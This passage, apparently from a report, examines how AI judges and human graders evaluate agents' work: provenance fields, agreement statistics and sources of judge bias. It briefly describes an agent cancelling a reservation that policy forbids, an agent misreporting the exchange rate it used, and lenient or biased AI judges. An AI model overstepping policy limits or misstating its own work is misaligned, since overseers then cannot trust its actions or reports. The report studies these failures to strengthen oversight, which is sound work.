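The opposite confusion arises when a person writes the rubric and an AI applies it. The AI judge applied the quarterly report's rubric correctly, but the rubric caused the error because it has no criterion about the date of the exchange rate.

A team that saw only the type `LLM_JUDGE` might replace the model with a more expensive one. Even if the new model applied the rubric perfectly, it could pass the same report. Adding the conversion policy to the rubric and showing the judge the official rate would fix the problem for less money. To tell whether the fault lies with the judge or the rubric, the team needs to know who wrote the criteria as well as who applied them. The same is true when a person applies a rubric drafted by an AI, because the AI's draft determines what the person looks for.

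### Annotators who use a chatbot and tell nobody

A company that hires outside annotators may buy AI grades without knowing it. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise texts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

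More recent figures vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected AI use mainly when someone copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small and the researchers could not be certain who had used AI, but measurement error is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

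Both studies concern written answers, not grades, so their rates don't apply directly to people who grade agents, but they give a sense of how much could go wrong. Suppose some of the human grades in the running example secretly come from a chatbot that always agrees with the AI judge. If the share is 8%, the judge's measured false-pass rate falls from 50% to about 48%. At 83.7%, it falls to about 13%, and the apparent agreement between human and AI reaches 96%.

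Asking annotators whether they used AI is not enough to find out. None of the 150 Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's study admitted to it, including those the researchers had flagged for suspected AI use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk appeared to reduce AI use, but 29% of the answers were then low quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, the researchers flagged none of the 50 people who were asked not to use AI, and four in the group that was not asked. The request may have helped, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

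Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about the same problem. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The survey did not measure how often crowdworkers actually submitted such answers. Of these 44 researchers, 25 had excluded the suspect answers, 12 had kept them with a warning label, and 6 had kept them without special treatment. The most common purpose of these studies was to evaluate AI models' output, so some suspect answers may well have become reference labels.

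Detecting AI use is likely to be harder for grades than for essays. The researchers in the survey relied heavily on writing style, and a pass or fail has none. Many also treated unusually fast work as a sign, but the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Requiring a written reason for each grade gives an auditor text to examine, although a chatbot can also write the reason.

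### What the label "AI" leaves out

Two AI grades can differ as much as two people's grades. A judge configuration is everything that determines an AI judge's behaviour: the model version, prompt, rubric version, settings and the material it received. If any of these changes, the company has a different judge, even if the name in the record stays the same.

*Why Judge Scores Need Provenance* (Bob, 2026), a blog post in the voice of an AI agent, describes two scores that were both labelled with the model name GPT-5.4 but could have come through different services, or from before and after a change to the rubric. The solution was to store each score with the name of the service and a hash of the prompt and rubric. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. In practice any edit to the text produces a new hash, so nobody has to remember to update a version number. This is one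 developer's practice and not a study, but the method needs few resources and is easy to copy.

That hash does not cover the settings or the material shown. Temperature, one of the settings, controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run. The material matters for the same reason it does for people. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, they added a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score, which they had picked at random from values below the pass mark.

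Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the note was present. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. One of the smaller Llama models showed no clear effect. Changing the temperature made little difference. In a separate test on industry data, the judge changed about 10% of its correct answers to match a wrong earlier label it was shown. Because the note also mentioned the revision and the number of attempts, the lower scores may not be due to the earlier score alone. Newer models may behave differently. Warning the models to disregard the note did not reduce the effect in the scoring test, so a company should not assume that an instruction will solve the problem.

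If the AI judge's prompt includes the accountant's grade, the judge's verdict isn't an independent second opinion. The record should list what was in the prompt, including any earlier grades.

### What the label "human" leaves out

People have no model version, but their expertise, training, independence and the material they saw distinguish one human evaluator from another in a similar way. A junior bookkeeper who had the rubric but had never read the conversion policy would pass the quarterly report, as the judge did. The record would show `HUMAN` for both the bookkeeper and the accountant who failed the report.

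Evaluators also have different kinds of expertise. The Hindustan Times column points out that an official can tell whether a chatbot has quoted a government rule correctly, while a citizen can tell whether the instructions are possible to follow. If a record's field contains only "expert", readers can't tell which of these the evaluator checked.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* shows that two groups of people can judge differently under the same instructions. For this 2026 benchmark, hired annotators and an internal team separately decided whether agents' work met a set of rubrics. On coding tasks, agreement with the final labels was 94.8% for the hired annotators and 86.2% for the internal team, giving equal weight to work that met the rubric and work that did not. On research tasks, the gap was under two points. The final labels came from settling the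 two groups' disagreements, so they are not an outside standard. Even so, a record that listed both groups only as "human" would hide the difference between them.

The instructions for that benchmark also told annotators not to consult each other's labels or any AI judge's prediction. A company can record an instruction like this and whether its software enforced it. An annotator who follows the instruction may still have a commercial interest in the result, for example because they work for the agent's developer.

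### Two schemes that separate the contributions

Bouzinier and Etin (2026), in *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*, tested a more detailed kind of record on six genetics papers, aiming to turn each paper's findings into structured statements that software could search. A geneticist annotated four papers by hand. An AI assistant drafted the annotations for the other two, and one of the researchers reviewed them.

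The project let reviewers flag a disagreement, suggestion or query on the manual annotations, and let the AI flag an uncertainty or assumption in its own drafts. The manual annotations received one disagreement, six suggestions and five queries, while the AI drafts had six uncertainties and six assumptions. Even the manual annotations had some automated help in converting free text into standard terms. A note marked these conversions so that a reader could compare the term with the original text.

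Of the nine items the AI drafted, the reviewer approved one unchanged and three with minor flags, edited five and rejected none. These counts are more informative than the label "human-reviewed" because they show that more than half the items needed changes. The reviewer was an expert in data curation, not genetics, and checked whether the annotations matched the papers, not whether the science was right. A pilot with six papers and one annotator cannot show how well the method works elsewhere. For the two papers with AI-drafted annotations, no second person wrote annotations from scratch, which would have shown how much the drafts influenced the review.

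Every statement in the pilot also had to cite a page and a short phrase in the source, or the software rejected it. The same rule would improve an AI's summary of a transcript, because the accountant could check each claim against the step it refers to. But the links would not show what the summary left out.

*Datasets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) covers whole datasets instead of single judgements. Its scheme, DataRubrics, has six categories of annotator: one human expert, several human experts, one human non-expert, several human non-experts, an AI model, and an automatic process such as a fixed rule. A dataset can have several entries, each with its own category. A separate section records who checked the annotations, so if an AI drafted them and a person approved them, the record can list the AI as annotator and the person as checker. The yes-or-no checklists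 that many conferences use would not record this.

DataRubrics still can't show whether a person saw an AI's answer before choosing her own. It also counts both subject specialists and members of the intended audience as experts, so the official and the citizen from the chatbot example would be in the same category.

Winata and colleagues also found that this information is hard to reconstruct later. Experts used the scheme to classify papers from a major AI conference, and second experts checked their work. When the team re-examined 100 entries with the help of an AI model's output, 26% were still wrong. In many of these errors, the experts had attributed human annotations to a model. A company that wants to know what people and models each contributed should therefore record it when the grading happens.

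### A minimal set of fields

Recording five fields with each judgement is enough to distinguish the cases above. The set is this report's own synthesis, not a published standard, and nobody has tested it in use.

- **Decided by:** the type and identifier of whoever settled the final grade.
- **Drafted by:** whoever proposed a grade for approval, if anyone did, together with the proposed grade.
- **Shown:** the material available before the decision, including any AI summary or earlier verdict.
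- **Rubric by:** the version of the criteria and who wrote them.
- **Other AI help:** any further use of AI, and how the company knows about it.

| Case | Decided by | Drafted by | Shown | Rubric by | Other AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant grades alone | Human | Nobody | Report, transcript | Human | None found by monitoring |
| Accountant approves the judge's grade | Human | AI judge | Report, transcript, AI verdict | Human | None found by monitoring |
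| Accountant sees the judge's grade, then enters her own | Human | Nobody | Report, transcript, AI verdict | Human | None found by monitoring |
| Accountant grades from a summary | Human | Nobody | Report, AI summary | Human | None found by monitoring |
| Judge applies the accountant's rubric | AI judge | Nobody | Report | Human | Not applicable |
| Judge applies an AI-written rubric | AI judge | Nobody | Report | AI | Not applicable |
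| Annotator secretly uses a chatbot | Human | Nobody | Report, transcript | Human | Not checked, or suspected |

Removing any one of the last four fields would make at least two rows identical. Each identifier should point to a separate entry for that evaluator, which gives an AI judge's full configuration or a person's expertise, training and employer. The company then writes these details once and adds a new entry when they change.

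Keeping the proposed grade as well as the final one also helps show whether a reviewer is deferring to the judge. When our accountant graded alone, she disagreed with the judge on 23 of the 100 reports. In the example where she accepted 15 of its wrong passes, she would change only eight of its grades. A fall from 23 to eight would be a warning that she had started to defer, provided the reports and the judge were otherwise the same.

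The last field is the least reliable, because an annotator who hides their use of a chatbot will also deny it. "Not checked" is an acceptable entry, and "annotator says none" is better than "none". Blind re-grading, which a later section describes, can help test such claims. When the company selects reference labels for its judge, it should leave out grades that involved an AI draft, verdict or summary, and treat grades as provisional if nobody checked for AI use.

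## How closely AI judges match human evaluators

When the accountant grades without seeing the judge's verdicts, the company can use her grades as reference labels and measure how often the judge agrees with her. In the running example, she graded all 100 reports this way, so the company can calculate the two most common measures of agreement.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items that two evaluators grade the same way. For the accountant and the judge it is 0.77.

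They would have agreed on many of these reports even if the judge had graded at random. The accountant passed 60% of the reports and the judge passed 77%. If the judge had handed out its passes by lottery, both evaluators would have passed 0.60 × 0.77 = 46.2% of the reports and both would have failed 0.40 × 0.23 = 9.2%. Chance alone would therefore produce an agreement of 0.554. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the evaluators cover:

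$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.77 - 0.554}{1 - 0.554} \approx 0.48,$$

where $p_a$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance gives 0, and evaluators who agree less often than chance get a negative value.

### How a high figure can hide a lenient judge

Neither 0.77 nor 0.48 tells the company that its judge passes half of the bad reports. Raw agreement can even rise while that problem stays the same. Suppose the agent improves until 95 of every 100 reports are good, and the judge still passes 95% of good reports and 50% of bad ones. With $g$ for the share of good reports,

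$$\text{raw agreement} = 0.95\,g + 0.50\,(1-g) = 0.50 + 0.45\,g.$$

Agreement rises from 0.77 to about 0.93 because there are fewer bad reports for the judge to miss, even though the judge has not improved. A judge that passed every report would catch no bad ones, yet its agreement would be higher, at 0.95.

The useless judge's kappa is 0, as it should be. But the kappa of the company's own judge has fallen from 0.48 to 0.37, although the judge is exactly as good as before. A kappa measured on one set of work therefore does not apply to another set with a different share of failures.

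Kappa also treats both kinds of error alike. Another judge could disagree with the accountant on 23 reports too, but by failing 20 good ones and passing only three bad ones. Its kappa would be 0.55, not far from the first judge's 0.48, but its false-pass rate would be 7.5% instead of 50%. A company that sends out every report its judge passes would much prefer this judge. To see the difference, the company also needs to know the share of bad work each judge passes and the share of good work it fails.

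### A judge that passed almost everything

A recent experiment shows how much these distinctions matter for real agents. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent can change bookings and orders in a database, and a written policy sets out which changes it may make. Im ran two agent models on 90 tasks, three times under each of four configurations that differed in their safeguards. This produced 2,160 conversations, which the study calls episodes. Four automatic evaluators graded every episode:

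- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored correct answer.
- An AI judge reads the transcript, without the correct answer or the policy.
- The same AI judge reads the transcript together with the policy.
- A simple rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

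In one episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The AI judge passes the episode, but the benchmark fails it because the database is wrong, and the rule fails it because the agent made a change when it should have made none.

The judge ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. When it graded the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

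The judge's 98.2% consistency could falsely reassure a team that checked nothing else, because the judge passed about 96% of all episodes. Two unrelated evaluators that each passed 96% of episodes at random would agree about 92% of the time.

### Measuring the evaluators against people

The benchmark's scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a product manager at the same company who had not helped design the study labelled 120 of the episodes. They worked separately, without seeing the automatic verdicts, the benchmark's correct answers or which model had run the task. For each episode they answered three questions: whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone.

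Their answers show that some of this grading is hard. The last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa. It estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "yes" answers.

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the request handled correctly? | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Did the agent follow the policy? First round | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
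| Did the agent follow the policy? Second round | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Was the decision to change data right? | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 |

After the first round, the annotators met to clarify the policy question. They decided that an agent complied if the final state respected the policy, even if the agent had corrected a mistake along the way. They then labelled all 120 episodes again on that question. Raw agreement rose and AC1 nearly doubled, but kappa fell slightly. Both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the chance agreement subtracted in calculating kappa.

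A team that wants to catch bad work would learn more from kappa than from AC1. AC1 does not fall just because the material contains few failures, but in the running example with 95 good reports, it would be about 0.92 for a judge that passes half of the bad ones. Kappa would be low for the same judge.

The annotators settled their remaining disagreements, over 62 episodes, by discussing the evidence and writing down a reason for each decision. Im then compared the automatic evaluators with the final labels, weighting each episode so that the sample represented all 2,160.

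The published results list "false pass" as 39.9% for the AI judge. This is the share of all episodes that the judge wrongly passed, since agreement, false passes and false fails add up to 100% in every row, apart from rounding. A rule that passed everything would match the annotators 56.8% of the time on whether the request was handled correctly, so 43.2% of the work was bad. In this report, the false-pass rate is the share of bad work that a judge passes, so the AI judge's rate is 0.399 ÷ 0.432, or about 92%.

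The table below converts the other results in the same way. The two judges that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, graded only the 120 labelled episodes. The kappas were calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Bad work passed | Good work failed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0.818 | 16% | 20% | 0.63 |
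| Simple rule | 0.766 | 50% | 3% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.584 | 92% | 3% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0.622 | 88% | 0% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 30% | 23% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0.580 | 0% | 74% | 0.23 |

GPT-4.1 mini without the policy and GPT-5.6 Sol with it have almost the same raw agreement, 0.584 and 0.580. But GPT-4.1 mini passes nearly all the bad work, while GPT-5.6 Sol passes none of it and fails three-quarters of the good work. Raw agreement therefore gives a company almost no basis for choosing between them. A company that most wants to let nothing bad through might accept GPT-5.6 Sol and pay people to recheck everything it fails.

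Showing the judge the airline's policy document made little difference with the small model and led to far too many failures with the strong one. The company in the running example may have more success showing the judge its conversion policy, because one exchange-rate rule is much simpler than an airline's rules on fares and cancellations, but it should test the new judge before relying on it.

### The forbidden changes

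Im looks closely at cases like the cancelled reservation, where the agent changed the database although the task called for no change. The annotators confirmed 11 of these in their sample. The GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Because the main experiment had shortened long transcripts, Im repeated the grading with the full text. The judge then passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy and none with it.

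The simple rule caught all 11 episodes, but it could not have missed any. Im counted an episode among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is exactly what the rule detects.

A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the agent's decision to change or not change data was wrong. The GPT-4.1 mini judge caught 8 of these, the rule caught 24, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the agent should have made a change but made the wrong one, or made it at the wrong time. The quarterly report is an example. The company wanted a report and the agent wrote one, so the rule would pass it without checking the exchange rate.

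However, GPT-5.6 Sol marked as failures 11 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect, while the rule failed only two. The overall difference between the two evaluators was too small to distinguish from chance, and the intervals were wide enough that either could be better. The rule needs no AI model, but someone has to specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change.

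None of the AI evaluators did well on policy compliance. The four in the main experiment agreed with the human annotators on between 59.5% and 67.2% of episodes, while a rule that always answered "compliant" would have scored 68.8%. The question itself is partly responsible, since the annotators agreed with each other only 65% of the time at first.

### How far the result extends

The main comparison, on all 2,160 episodes, used a small model that was more than a year old when the study appeared. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more relevant to anyone choosing a judge today, but they cover only 120 episodes. Six passes out of 11 forbidden changes is consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%, even if the 11 cases are independent. All the judges came from one developer and used similar prompts, and both settings were customer service.

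The human labels also have weaknesses, since both annotators worked for the same company and one had designed the study. To check whether the settled disagreements had affected the result, Im recalculated it using only the labels on which both annotators had independently agreed. The simple rule and the benchmark's scoring still matched the annotators' labels clearly better than the AI judge did on whether the agent had handled the request correctly and whether it had been right to change data. The order of the evaluators changed on policy compliance, so Im does not rank them on that question.

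Im cites a 2026 analysis by Advani of 9,876 runs on the same benchmark, which also found that AI judges were poor at telling failures from successes. Their best score was 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark's own scoring also misses some failures, because an agent can break the policy and still leave the database in the right state. Rabinovich and colleagues, whom Im also cites, found hidden violations of this kind in 8 to 17% of the agents' changes in the airline setting.

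### Studies with much higher agreement

Other researchers have reported AI judges that match people closely, in one case on the same airline tasks. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent's performance depends on whether its user is an expert. They divided each task into subgoals, each written as a short note such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The judge, GPT-4.1, received the transcript with one note at a time and decided whether the agent had achieved that subgoal. It graded each subgoal several times, and the majority verdict counted.

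A person then checked samples of these verdicts. For an agent running on GPT-5, kappa was 0.84 on 42 subgoals from the airline tasks and 0.92 on 31 subgoals from ToolSandbox, a test that involves jobs such as sending messages and setting reminders. These are the best-known figures because Chong and colleagues put them first, but they checked three other agents as well:

| Agent's model | Kappa, airline tasks | Kappa, ToolSandbox |
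|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The full range is therefore 0.60 to 0.94. Each figure comes from nine or ten conversations, and subgoals from the same conversation are not independent. When the person marked a verdict as ambiguous, the researchers counted it as agreement with the judge, which may have raised the figures.

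In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement on harder work. Their agents received a copy of a hacked server's disk and had to explain the attack and propose how to repair the damage. Security experts had written 280 checkpoints for the ten servers in the test. Each checkpoint was worth up to three points for detecting a problem and up to two for the plan to fix it. Three AI judges from different developers scored every report, and the researchers averaged their scores.

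To test the judges, a security expert graded 60 of the checkpoints, each for ten different attempts, without seeing the AI scores. The judges' scores differed from the expert's by 0.15 points on average, and kappa was 0.94. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert, so the AI grades did not overstate the agents' performance in this test.

This 0.94 is a quadratic-weighted kappa, which isn't comparable with the 0.48 from the running example. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size, so on a scale from 0 to 3, a one-point difference counts a ninth as much as a three-point difference. This makes sense for partial marks, but it can hide a serious problem if the company later turns the marks into passes and fails.

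Suppose an expert gives 25 pieces of work each of the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. An AI judge gives the same scores, except that it raises every 2 to a 3. The weighted kappa is 0.92. But if only full marks count as a pass, the judge passes 25 of the 75 pieces that should fail, and the ordinary kappa of the pass-or-fail verdicts is 0.50. There is no evidence that the judges in SecRespond made this mistake, and their slight strictness is evidence against it. Still, a company that wanted to use them to approve or reject repair plans would need to measure their errors at its own pass mark.

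Any two of the three judges gave exactly the same score on 72 to 75% of checkpoints, so they agreed with one another less closely than the 0.94 might suggest. Averaging their scores probably removed some of their errors, so a company that uses only one judge should not expect the same result. Only one expert graded the sample, so the study cannot show how closely two experts would have agreed.

### Why the results differ so much

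The airline tasks offer the most informative comparison, because the model and benchmark were the same. Im also tested the larger GPT-4.1 as a judge of whole episodes, and its results correspond to a kappa of about 0.15. In the study by Chong and colleagues, GPT-4.1 reached 0.71 to 0.93 on airline subgoals. The samples and human graders differed, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

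A more likely explanation is that the judges had different tasks and different information. Im's judge had to work out what the agent should have done, then decide whether the whole conversation was acceptable. Chong and colleagues gave their judge notes on what to look for, so whoever wrote the notes had in effect already done the difficult part of the grading. If a note specified that the agent should cancel a certain reservation, for example, the judge only had to find the cancellation in the transcript.

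This also limits what the high kappas can show. The notes describe what the agent has to do, but Chong and colleagues left out ToolSandbox's list of what it must not do. A judge can therefore assess every listed subgoal correctly without being asked whether the agent made a forbidden change. The rubric for the quarterly report had a similar gap.

Agreement on single steps also overstates agreement on whole tasks. The airline sample had about four subgoals per conversation. If a judge recognises each achieved subgoal 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recognise all four in only 81% of the conversations where all four were achieved.

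Agreement between AI judges and human experts can be low when a task is more open-ended, such as writing a research plan. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from two versions of an AI model for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each pair of plans, with 45 minutes allotted for each assessment. A jury of three leading AI models then graded the plans under the same guidelines. The kappa between the jury's majority verdict and the experts' consensus was 0.297.

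Goel and colleagues conclude that the jury's grades are noisy for a single plan but useful in total. This is reasonable for finding out which of two models writes better plans, because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. It doesn't help someone decide whether one particular plan is sound. Errors that consistently go in one direction also don't cancel out. If a judge passes nearly all bad work, as GPT-4.1 mini did, more episodes will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong pass rate.

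| Study | What the judge decided | What it knew about the right answer | Human reference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im | Whether the agent handled a whole request correctly | Nothing, or the policy | Two people, 120 episodes | 0.05–0.46 |
| Chong and colleagues | Whether the agent achieved one subgoal | The subgoal | One check of 27–42 subgoals per sample | 0.60–0.94 |
| Wang and colleagues | How many points to give for one checkpoint | The checkpoint and its criteria | One expert, 60 checkpoints | 0.94 (weighted) |
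| Goel and colleagues | How good a research plan was | The experts' guidelines | Three experts for each of 100 goals | 0.30 |

The pattern fits the explanation above, but four studies with different tasks and models cannot prove it. Im's range in the table covers the judges listed earlier. In that study, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people less often after it received the policy, so extra information did not always help. A long document that the judge has to interpret evidently differs from a specific statement of the expected result.

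The type of agent also matters. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025), which Im describes as the closest earlier work, covers agents that use websites. Experts reviewed 1,302 attempts and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. AgentRewardBench compares these labels with the judgements of 12 AI judges and with the results of the fixed rules used in the original tests. Fewer attempts passed the fixed rules than the experts marked as successful. A company that checked its AI judge only against such rules could therefore mistake a correct pass for leniency.

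Judging an agent's steps is a separate problem from judging its final answer. Im cites a 2026 study by Mohammadi in which AI judges found 45% of the defects in transcripts whose final answers were correct. A judge could have this weakness and still have a high kappa for final answers.

### Whether human agreement sets a ceiling

Human evaluators also disagree with one another, and many researchers argue that an AI judge should not have to agree with people more often than people agree among themselves. OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. On this view, the grader is five percentage points short of the best possible result, rather than the 34 points that separate it from perfect agreement.

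It is unfair to expect an AI judge to always match human evaluators who disagree with each other. If two accountants agree on only 71% of reports, a judge cannot match both of them every time, and a company that rejects it for that reason would have to reject the accountants too. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the experts agreed unanimously on which plan was better for only 33 of the 100 goals, so the low kappa of the study's AI jury partly reflects how hard the question was.

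But 71% is not a true ceiling. Suppose each comparison has one right answer out of two, and each expert finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.82$. A perfect judge would agree with an expert whenever the expert was right, or 82% of the time, which is well above the supposed ceiling. Under the same assumptions, a grader that agrees with the experts 66% of the time is right in about 75% of cases. It is then about eight points less accurate than an expert, not five. GDPval's comparisons are not this simple, and for some professional work there may be no single right answer, but the calculation shows why agreement between people and accuracy are different things.

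A group of experts can also be more accurate than any one of its members. With the same $p$, the majority of three independent experts would be right about 92% of the time. Comparing an AI judge with a consensus of experts is therefore a more demanding test than comparing it with one person's grades.

Consensus among human evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. Three accountants who had never read the conversion policy would all pass the quarterly report, and an AI judge that correctly failed it would be marked wrong for disagreeing. People can also agree more often because they have changed what they count as a violation, as Im's annotators did when they decided to ignore policy breaches that the agent later corrected. That decision may have been sensible, but the rise in agreement from 65% to 74% does not show that either annotator had become better at spotting violations.

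### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

In 2025, Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test, a formal way to decide whether an AI model can replace a human annotator. At least three people grade the same sample. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely that person and the AI judge each match the others. The AI judge gets a small allowance because it costs less. It passes if a statistical test shows that, with this allowance, it does at least as well as the person left out in at least half of these comparisons.

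This standard is a better basis for a decision than a fixed threshold, such as a kappa of 0.8, because it adjusts to the difficulty of the task. The company in the running example cannot use it yet because only one accountant graded the reports. The company would have to pay at least two more people to grade a sample.

The test still measures how well a judge matches people, so it cannot detect a mistake that they all share. It can also be too easy to pass when bad work is rare. Suppose 95% of the reports are good, and each accountant fails 3% of the good reports and catches 80% of the bad ones, independently of the others. Two accountants then agree on slightly less than 93% of the reports. A judge that passes everything agrees with each of them on slightly more than 93%, so it would look like an acceptable replacement even though it catches no bad reports. The company should include plenty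 of bad reports in the sample and check the judge's false-pass rate separately.

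## Where the errors of each kind of evaluator come from

The AI judge in the running example passes half of the bad reports. The company can discover this by comparing the judge's grades with the accountant's, but it needs to know the cause to fix the problem. If the judge lacks the conversion policy, somebody can add the policy to its prompt. That wouldn't help if the judge passes bad reports because it gives higher marks to longer ones. People and code checks make mistakes for other reasons.

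### Facts the judge does not have

The judge passed the quarterly report because it did not have the company's conversion policy. Suppose the missing policy explains 12 of the judge's 20 wrong passes. If the company adds the policy and the official rate, and the judge applies them correctly, the false-pass rate falls from 50% to only 20%, because the other eight wrong passes have a different cause.

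More information can also do harm, as it did with the strong judge in Im's airline tasks. If the company can put the missing fact into a program, it may not need the judge for that check. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026) propose a procedure for choosing judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They use code for any check against a known right answer and have the judge assess only what a rubric can define.

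### Trusting the agent's own account

Suppose the agent writes in its commentary, "We converted all balances at the official rate for 30 June," but the transcript shows that it used the rate for 8 July. A judge that has the policy but not the transcript may pass the report because the sentence matches the policy.

A false statement about who did the work can change a judge's grade. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten AI models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and had the same models grade the selections on seven-point scales. Notes attributed the selections either to the judge itself or to another language model, and half of the notes were false. Average scores were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the note attributed the selection to the judge, whether or not this was true.

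The result suggests that a company should not rely on a judge to ignore unsupported claims. It does not measure how readily a judge believes an agent's description of its own work, because the researchers wrote these notes and the notes were about authorship.

The company can give the judge the log of the agent's tool calls and require it to cite the entry that supports each claim. This works only if the log contains the relevant step. Removing the agent's claims is harder, because they are part of the report that the judge has to grade.

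### Order and length

The order in which an AI judge sees two answers can affect which one it chooses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The prompt included a warning against this bias, and Kohli randomised the order of the answers, but all nine judges still leaned towards the answer labelled A.

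Over many comparisons, randomising the order stops the bias from consistently favouring one agent, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. A company that needs reliable individual verdicts can run each comparison in both orders and keep only the verdicts where the judge chooses the same answer both times. This doubles the cost and leaves some pairs without a verdict. Grading each piece of work separately, as DeShong and colleagues did, avoids the order bias.

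Length also affects separate grades. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from US physicians, then score and rank all the answers to each question. After the researchers accounted for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. In simulated consultations with patients, the improvement was between 1.66 and 3.00 places.

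Some of this may reflect real quality, because a longer answer can be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues matched long answers with unrelated questions. The answers still received high scores, which completeness cannot explain.

The company could test its own judge by adding two pages of accurate but irrelevant commentary to the 40 bad reports and grading them again. If the judge passes more than 20, length is part of the problem. A page limit for the agent would help, but too tight a limit would also remove explanations the reader needs.

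### Self-preference

Panickssery and colleagues drew attention to self-preference in 2024 with experiments on news summaries. AI judges favoured their own summaries, and models that were better at recognising their own text showed a stronger preference. This raised the possibility that judges favour their own work because they recognise it.

A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

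Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, also point out that a model that cannot solve a problem may be unable to recognise a wrong solution, and will then vote for some wrong answers more or less at random, including its own. To control for this, the researchers repeated four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. Whenever the judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same competitor, and measured whether the judge was less likely to vote for the replacement.

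For one set of news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summary with an average probability of 49%. The figure for other models' inferior summaries works out at about 67%, so GPT-4 was not favouring itself. Across all the experiments, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, but not all of it. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers.

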